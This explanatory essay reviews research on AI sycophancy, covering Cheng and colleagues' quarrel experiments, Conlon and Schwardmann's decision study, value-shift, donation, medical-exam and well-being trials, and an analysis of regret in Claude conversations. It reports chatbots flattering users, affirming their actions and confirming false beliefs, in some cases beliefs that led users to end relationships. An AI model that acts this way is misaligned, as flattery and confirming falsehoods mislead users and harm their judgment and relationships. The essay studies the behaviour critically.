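The measure leaves out replies that took no explicit side, and a typical model took a side on only about 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. If it affirmed 87 percent of those, it explicitly approved of about 770 actions, or a quarter of the total, so 87 percent isn't the chance that a user will hear approval. Counting the other replies in different ways didn't change the general pattern.

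The human rate for the Reddit posts had to be zero because Cheng and colleagues chose posts whose writers Reddit users had condemned. A second group of people reading the same posts would probably have excused some of the writers. Cheng and colleagues report that the result held when they used judgments from paid online workers instead.

*Science* published the study and later printed a letter about it, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University. Meng accepts that the experiments show a causal effect on users, but questions the study's comparison with humans. In a passage quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis Says, 2026), he points out that people are sycophantic too, and that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people treat each other in real life. Someone who tells her best friend about a quarrel will probably hear that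 she was right. Meng also worries that a less agreeable AI might seem less empathetic and discourage people from using it.

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues concede that no single human comparison is perfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, sometimes all at once. They compared AI with strangers who had no stake in the quarrel because people often see AI as a neutral outsider. That choice seems reasonable, since a user who knows that her friend is biased can allow for it but may not do the same for a chatbot.

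### Three experiments on quarrels

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts that other users had condemned. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the critics, and then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives, such as one about excluding someone, and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the AI to either approve or disapprove of what the person had done.

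Participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with an agreeing reply than with a disapproving one.

| Experiment | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
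| Imagined conflict, reply supposedly from a person or an AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when the conflict was real, perhaps because people already had firm views about it. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an agreeing one. This analysis was exploratory, but messages are closer to behaviour than ratings are.

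A friendly tone didn't change these judgments, and neither did believing that the reply came from a person rather than an AI, although people trusted the adviser more when they thought it was a person. People who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected. The effects may have occurred because replies that agreed with the user mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often and rarely considered that person's point of view.

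It is harder to say which group's judgment was worse. For the imagined conflicts, Reddit users had condemned the behaviour, which gives some standard for comparison. For the real ones, nobody knows who was right, and a person who did nothing wrong may have nothing to apologize for. But the researchers chose the AI's position at random, so it carried no information about the conflict. The full-point gap therefore shows that something irrelevant affected people's judgments, as the order of the trolley cases affected the philosophers', but not which group went wrong.

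### Why people preferred the agreeing AI

Participants rated agreeing replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality than disapproving ones, trusted the agreeing adviser more, and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people find approval rewarding because they like to think of themselves as decent, and that approval requires nothing of them. Some participants called the agreeing AI "objective" or "fair". Companies that train their models on users' ratings may therefore make the models more sycophantic without intending to.

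An agreeing AI is easy to prefer, though, when the alternative calls the user's behaviour unacceptable. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, gave 500 people short conversations with three unlabelled AIs. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged their views. Asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent picked the agreeing AI. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

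Warning people about sycophancy doesn't seem to protect them much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with an AI that took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered their trust in the AI's morals by 0.18 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on how right they felt (−0.08, 95 percent confidence interval −0.19 to 0.03) or on their willingness to repair the conflict.

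The title of that paper is a little too strong. Under its preregistered plan, an effect counted as negligible only if the interval excluded a benefit of 0.15, and this interval doesn't. The warning may have had a small effect on how right people felt they were, about half the size of its effect on trust.

### An agreeing AI compared with what?

Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeing AI with a disapproving one, so their experiments can't show how much each contributed to the difference in people's ratings. In the live chats, people rated themselves at about 5.2 out of 7 after talking to the agreeing AI and 4.2 after talking to the disapproving one. Suppose Priya is thinking about why she didn't invite a colleague to her birthday. If she would have rated herself 4.7 without any AI, each AI would move her rating by half a point. If she would have rated herself 5.2, the agreeing AI would change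 nothing, and the disapproving one would account for the whole difference.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues provide some evidence for the second possibility. In one of their experiments, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either an agreeing or a neutral AI. Those who talked to the agreeing AI did not blame the other person more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were no less able to take that person's perspective. In a separate three-week study, people who talked to an agreeing AI felt more certain of their views than those who talked to a challenging AI, but not significantly more certain than those who talked to a neutral one.

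Agreement may still be harmful. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral AI partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. If so, the neutral AI may also have made people feel more justified, and comparing it with an agreeing AI would miss the effect they share. Measuring that effect requires a group that talks to no AI.

### Thirty choices with and without an AI

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) included such a group in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, most with real money at stake. They decided, for example, how much of $3 to give a stranger, how to divide money between savings and a stock fund, or what tax someone owed.

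For each choice, people first said which way they were leaning. They then decided straight away, chatted for about three minutes with an ordinary AI, or chatted with one given an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. The opening message, which people could edit, told the AI which way they leaned. The researchers measured the gap between the final choices of people who had initially leaned in opposite directions.

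The ordinary AI was sycophantic. On average, 62 percent of the considerations it raised in a conversation supported the person's leaning, and it flattered people more than it criticized them in all 30 tasks. Yet it narrowed the gap. Without an AI, the two sides ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. After the chat, those who had leaned towards a higher number chose 0.113 lower, and those who had leaned towards a lower number chose 0.103 higher, so the gap shrank by

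0.113 + 0.103 = 0.216

That is about a fifth of the original gap. The more sycophantic AI narrowed the gap by only 0.03 (interval roughly −0.04 to 0.10), which is compatible with no effect. So extra sycophancy removed most of the benefit, but the AI still didn't push people noticeably further apart.

Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82 percent predicted the opposite, that the ordinary AI would push people further apart. When Conlon and Schwardmann looked at each task separately, the AI narrowed the gap in ten tasks and widened it in one. Their test was lenient, and about three tasks out of 30 would pass it by chance alone.

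A biased adviser can have this effect if it is less biased than the person it advises. Suppose Yusuf is inclined to put his money in the stock fund, and has thought of four reasons to do so and one reason not to. The ordinary AI gives him five new considerations, three for the fund and two against. He now has seven for and three against, so the share in favour has fallen from 80 to 70 percent. In the more sycophantic chats, 77 percent of the considerations supported the person's leaning. If about four of the five new considerations favoured the fund, Yusuf would have eight for and two against, the same 80 percent he started with. His initial four reasons to one are invented, but the example fits another finding of the study, that the balance of arguments predicted the effect on choices better than flattery did.

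### Whether the choices got better

Moving towards the views of people who disagree with you isn't always an improvement. Someone who wants to give a stranger half her money may have good reasons, so an AI that talks her down to a dollar hasn't necessarily corrected a mistake. The clearest evidence of benefit comes from tasks with a right answer, such as the tax problem, where the ordinary AI reduced errors by a small amount, 0.12 standard deviations.

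For tasks that depend on a person's own preferences, Conlon and Schwardmann rely on confidence as a sign that people learned something. People were more certain that they had made the best choice for themselves after talking to the ordinary AI. But the more sycophantic AI raised confidence even more, although it seems to have reduced errors less. Confidence may therefore reflect encouragement as much as learning, so it is weak evidence that anyone chose better.

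The study also can't show that talking to an AI helps more than thinking alone. People without an AI went straight to their decision, while the others spent another three minutes on the problem. Conlon and Schwardmann reply that the content of the chat clearly mattered, since the more sycophantic version had a smaller effect, and that the effect was no larger in tasks where people took longer. But even if both points are right, the extra time could still have helped somewhat. To test this, the study needed a group that spent three minutes thinking in silence, or listing arguments on paper as Franklin did.

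### Reconciling the two studies

Much of the apparent conflict may come from the choice of comparison, and both results could hold for the same people. Cheng and colleagues found a large difference between an agreeing AI and a disapproving one, while Conlon and Schwardmann found a modest difference between an ordinary AI and no AI.

Conclusions about users' preferences also depend on which AIs a study compares. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic AI slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This suggests that people like some agreement but not an unlimited amount, and they could still dislike an AI that condemns them.

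Another difference is that Cheng and colleagues told their AI which side to take. They report that their agreeing model endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do, but an ordinary model can approve of an action and still mention a drawback. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Steve Rathje and colleagues in which standard models had no effect on people's views about four divisive political issues, while models told to agree or disagree sometimes did. Rathje and colleagues measured attitudes, as Cheng and colleagues did, which suggests that the instructions matter more than whether researchers measure attitudes or choices.

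The subject of the conversation probably matters too. In the stock fund task, the AI has the rules and a good deal of information about investing, so it can point out something Yusuf has overlooked. When Priya describes her birthday party, all the AI's information about her colleague comes from her, so even a model with no tendency to flatter would get a one-sided account. Her opinion of herself is also at stake, whereas few people feel ashamed of misjudging a tax bill. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm on subjects closer to a person's identity.

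There is good evidence that a strongly agreeing AI leaves people more self-righteous than a critical one does. The evidence that a typical chatbot makes people more self-righteous than they would have been on their own is weak, because none of these studies had people talk to an ordinary AI about their own quarrels and compared how right they felt with a group that had talked to nobody.

### AI that argues back

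In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested an AI instructed to disagree with users. People described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and the AI argued against that evidence over three rounds. Their belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop was still present two months later. This is encouraging for the view that people can evaluate good arguments when someone else supplies them, especially since many had assumed that people who believe conspiracy theories could not be persuaded by argument.

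But the researchers had chosen a task where the facts supported the AI's position. Cheng and colleagues' experiments show that an AI can also shift people's judgments when it takes a position at random. An AI that argues well is therefore useful only if there is reason to expect it to be right or the user can check what it tells her.

An AI that agrees with a person can do harm even when everything it says is true. A task that Peter Wason devised in 1960 illustrates this. Participants learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule, and try to find the rule by proposing other sets of three. Many guess that the numbers must be even and go up by two, so they try 8, 10, 12. When the experimenter confirms that this set fits, these participants become more confident in their guess. But the rule is only that the numbers must rise, and they would have found this out sooner by trying a set that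 breaks their own rule, such as 1, 2, 3.

An AI that keeps giving examples like 8, 10, 12 would make the mistake harder to notice. Batista and Griffiths tested this idea with 557 people in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), comparing an ordinary chatbot with versions that gave confirming or disconfirming feedback. Conlon and Schwardmann say the results suggest that using AI may strengthen people's tendency to look for confirmation. As in the example of Yusuf, an AI helps by bringing up what a person has left out, while more of what they already had does little good.

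An AI can therefore offer some of the criticism that people miss when they reason alone, and an ordinary AI does this to a modest extent even while it flatters them. It is a poor substitute for someone who actually disagrees, because it usually follows the user's lead and most people would rather keep talking to the version that agrees with them. Priya could ask the AI for the strongest case her colleague would make, or ask the colleague directly. She could also describe the quarrel to the AI without saying which side she was on. Both ways of using the AI seem sensible, although these experiments didn't test either.

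## What talking a decision through with an AI does to values, choices and well-being

An AI that takes no side could still change how much weight a person gives to different considerations, because even a conversation without recommendations will dwell on some more than others. Designers have built several reflection aids on the idea that an AI that takes no side might avoid the problems of both flattery and condemnation. These systems prompt people to examine what they want and why. Reflecti-Mate, for example, asks people questions about a personal decision without telling them what to do, and ProberBot questions people while they make investment decisions.

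### Values after talking to a neutral AI

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested this with 200 American adults. Each participant wrote advice on three real dilemmas posted on Reddit, all of which set the poster's interests against those of people close to them. One poster was considering a better job in another city but had a partner who liked their current one. Another was an 18-year-old who wanted to become a personal trainer, while his stepfather wanted him to study law.

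After each piece of advice, participants read 19 short descriptions of people with different values and rated how much each resembled them, from 1 to 6. The researchers subtracted each participant's average rating, so that only relative priorities counted, and then calculated

personal focus = average for personal values − average for social values

Personal values include achievement and independence, and social values include security, tradition and concern for others.

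Nobody used AI for the first and third dilemmas. For the second, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. The researchers told each AI to act as a "thinking partner" that never recommends anything or settles the question. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written text of about 350 words restating the considerations already in the post.

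Compared with the readers, people who talked to an AI shifted toward personal values by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini (d = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37). This was mostly because they gave more importance to success and status. They didn't rate concern for others much lower than before.

By the third dilemma, the AI groups' differences from the control group had narrowed to between −0.06 and 0.08 points. But roughly a third of this narrowing came from the control group, which kept drifting toward personal values, and the AI groups were still somewhat above where they had started. Each difference also has a margin of error of about 0.26 points, so a small lasting shift is possible.

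The cause of the shift is unclear. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the AI models lean towards the individualistic values of Western societies, which would explain why all three moved people in the same direction. But as in Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people who talked to the AI also had extra time to think, in this case nearly four minutes. Thinking longer about what a stranger stands to gain from a better job might shift people the same way without any AI.

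The results don't show that anyone's values got worse. Suppose Marta has a job offer in another city and leans slightly toward staying with her partner. She talks to an AI, comes to care a little more about her career and accepts the job that evening. If her old priorities return by morning, she has made the same kind of mistake as the students who took home a cat poster. But if she had been neglecting her own ambitions for years, the conversation may have corrected a mistake. Rahman and colleagues didn't ask participants which priorities they endorsed on reflection. They also didn't score which option people recommended, so nobody knows whether the shift changed any advice. If Marta is unsure, she could wait a day before replying, as Franklin would have.

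### Donations after talking to an AI, a person or nobody

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether advice changes what people do with money. About a quarter of the 572 participants served as advisers. The rest decided how they would split £97 between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation if they won it in a lottery. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and the others decided alone.

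| | Average donation | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to an AI | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Talked to a person | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| Talked to nobody | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

None of the differences was significant, and the paper's full title concludes that neither kind of advice "changes incentivised behaviour". That conclusion is too strong. The £4.60 difference between talking to an AI and talking to nobody has a margin of error of nearly £6, so the AI could have reduced donations by about £10, or a third. The observed difference was only 2.4 times as likely under the hypothesis of no effect as under the alternative.

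The AI could also have changed individuals' preferences without changing the average if it brought generous and stingy people closer together, as ordinary AI did with opposing sides in Conlon and Schwardmann's study. Maier and colleagues asked people for an initial preference only if they were about to receive advice, so the experiment can't show how much people would have changed their minds without it.

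The AI may have had so little effect because its suggestions were mostly close to what another participant would have suggested. The amounts it suggested to participants averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. But when the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, so it seems to have adapted its advice to the people it was talking to. Participants still rated the AI as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers.

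### When an AI's analysis spoils a right answer

Exam questions have correct answers, unlike the question of how much to give to charity. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, gave questions from the American medical licensing exam to 162 people who reported medical training or experience. (This is a different Cheng from the one who led the research on quarrels.) Participants answered a question, read an AI's analysis of it and could then change their answer.

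The analyses helped overall, raising accuracy from 45.7 to 57.5 percent. Averaged across eight models, participants changed a wrong answer to the right one in 17.3 percent of trials and a right answer to a wrong one in 2.8 percent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, they never changed a right answer to a wrong one. With one of the small models, they did so in 6.6 percent of trials and corrected a wrong answer in 15.1 percent.

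Cheng and colleagues argue that some of the harm comes from how the AI presents information. In one question, a patient had earwax but reported hearing well. A participant who had answered correctly changed her answer after the AI mentioned that the wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss. Another participant gave up a correct answer about cervical cancer because a phrase about the cell cycle caught his attention. In each case, a plausible remark seems to have led the participant to give one consideration too much weight, as writing about a poster may do. Wrong information can't explain all such changes. Participants who started with the right answer switched to a wrong one 10.3 percent of the time when the model's own answer was wrong, but they also did so 5.6 percent of the time when it was correct.

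The evidence that wording was responsible is weak, though. No participants reconsidered the questions without an AI, and people who look at a hard question twice sometimes abandon the right answer. Participants also explained their changes only after learning the correct answer, so their explanations may be rationalizations. The most common pattern was deference to the AI, which Cheng and colleagues treat as a sign of authority bias. But someone who gets fewer than half the questions right has good reason to defer to a model like GPT-5.1, which got 87 percent right.

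The evidence is mixed on whether having the AI reason for longer helps. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, tested models that write out their reasoning, mainly on questions about images and diagrams, and made them give an answer after every step. The models often reached the right answer early and then reasoned their way to a wrong one. Stopping at the first right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 percentage points on average, but that requires the answer key, and a model that answers after every step will sometimes be right by luck. Simply cutting the reasoning short didn't prevent these errors. Longer reasoning also usually beat none, and on one set of mathematical problems it raised a model's accuracy from 26 to 53 percent. So more reasoning can improve a model's answers on average while spoiling some of them, but it can't supply facts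 about Marta's partner that she never mentioned.

### Following advice without feeling better

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that followed people for longer. The institute recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies and interests instead. About 95 percent of participants answered questions again two to three weeks later.

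By then, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. This is limited evidence of influence, because 59.5 percent of the hobby group said the same and nobody checked what either group had actually done. People didn't seem much more cautious when more was at stake. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62 percent reported following the advice.

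Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, life satisfaction and similar matters into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem fared worse than the hobby group by 0.09 points (95 percent interval 0.03 to 0.15). Two to three weeks later, the difference was 0.02 (interval from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better). The early difference could be a mild form of what happens when people ruminate. But the researchers say that the conversations temporarily improved well-being whatever people discussed, so those who talked about problems may just have improved less.

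People who followed the advice did improve more than those who didn't, by 0.11 points at the follow-up. Suppose this was a real benefit of advice about personal problems, and advice about hobbies did nothing. The people who discussed a problem should then have ended up ahead of the hobby group by about

0.756 × 0.11 = 0.08

This is outside the interval. In the hobby group, too, people who followed the advice improved by 0.17 more than those who didn't. More likely, people with the energy to act on a suggestion were already doing better, or acting on any sensible suggestion helps a little.

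The researchers gave the AI some background about a random half of the people who discussed a problem, which seems to have helped slightly. In that half, 77.7 percent followed the advice, compared with 73.6 percent of the others, and well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 points higher (interval 0.01 to 0.08). But people in that half were still no better off than those who had talked about hobbies.

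The trial doesn't show that talking to an AI about a problem is useless, because every group talked to an AI and there was no comparison group that talked to a friend or wrote in a diary. A well-being score after three weeks is also a crude test of advice. Someone who sees a doctor about a lump on the AI's advice may spend those weeks worrying and still be glad she went. There was little evidence of serious harm. In every group, about 6 to 8 percent of people developed signs of depression or anxiety. The researchers had blocked potentially harmful replies, though they estimate that fewer than 1 percent of participants would have seen one.

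### Whom people want to talk to next

People who discuss a problem with an AI may also become more likely to take the next one to an AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather tell an AI or a human stranger about a recent emotional experience. In two experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned people to one or the other for a five-minute chat, regardless of their preference.

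People who chose the AI and got it rated the conversation more highly than people who talked to a stranger. Those who wanted a human but got the AI were somewhat more satisfied than people who talked to a stranger, but didn't find the conversation more empathetic or enjoyable. In an automated check, the AI's replies were equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen it, so the choice seems to have affected how people took them. Afterwards, 70 percent of those assigned to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46 percent of those assigned to a human.

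Shi and colleagues then worked with OpenAI on a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The table shows the share who said they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues, and the share who said they would choose a human. Participants could pick both.

| Daily topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
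| Anything they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Not personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

More than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled dropped out or didn't meet the researchers' requirements. People who disliked talking to a chatbot every day probably dropped out at a higher rate, which could exaggerate the overall rise in the share choosing AI. The comparison between topics is more convincing, as long as similar people dropped out of each group.

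This change in preference could simply be learning. Many people who try an AI find it more supportive than they expected, and it is reasonable to return to something that helped. But a person's comfort after a chat is a poor measure of what she might lose by talking to her friends less. A friend may remember the problem a month later, or point out that she has described the same quarrel three times. Shi and colleagues asked people only about their preferences, so the trial doesn't show whether anyone confided in friends less.

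### Regret in real conversations

None of these experiments followed people through a major decision to see whether they regretted it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, instead looked for regret in 1.5 million Claude conversations from about a week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

To protect people's privacy, the researchers had AI models read and classify the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. Another rated how far users had handed the AI decisions that depended on personal values, for example by asking what to text a partner and sending the answer word for word. If the rating was moderate or severe, the model looked for signs that the user had acted against their values. The main sign was regret, as when someone wrote "I should have listened to my own intuition".

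The models detected such signs in 0.018 percent of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it at once, and some felt the words weren't really theirs.

Sharma and colleagues think the true rate is probably higher, because someone who regrets a message a month later has little reason to come back and tell the AI. The rate is a share of all conversations, about 40 percent of which were about software. Among people who asked for help with a breakup, it would be much higher. But classification errors could also inflate the rate. If the model wrongly labeled just one conversation in 10,000 as showing regret, false positives would make up more than half of the 270 cases.

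Even a perfect count wouldn't show that the AI caused the regret. People also regret messages they wrote themselves, and the data include no comparable group who wrote their own. A person may regret a message because it got a cold reply, even if sending it was a sensible choice.

Users can also feel no regret when something has gone badly wrong. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs that the AI had confirmed, for example that the police were watching them. Some ended relationships because of these beliefs. Most of these users expressed no regret, because they still held the beliefs. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave favourable ratings more often than average when they had adopted false beliefs. They did so much less often when they had acted against their values, probably because many already regretted what they had done.
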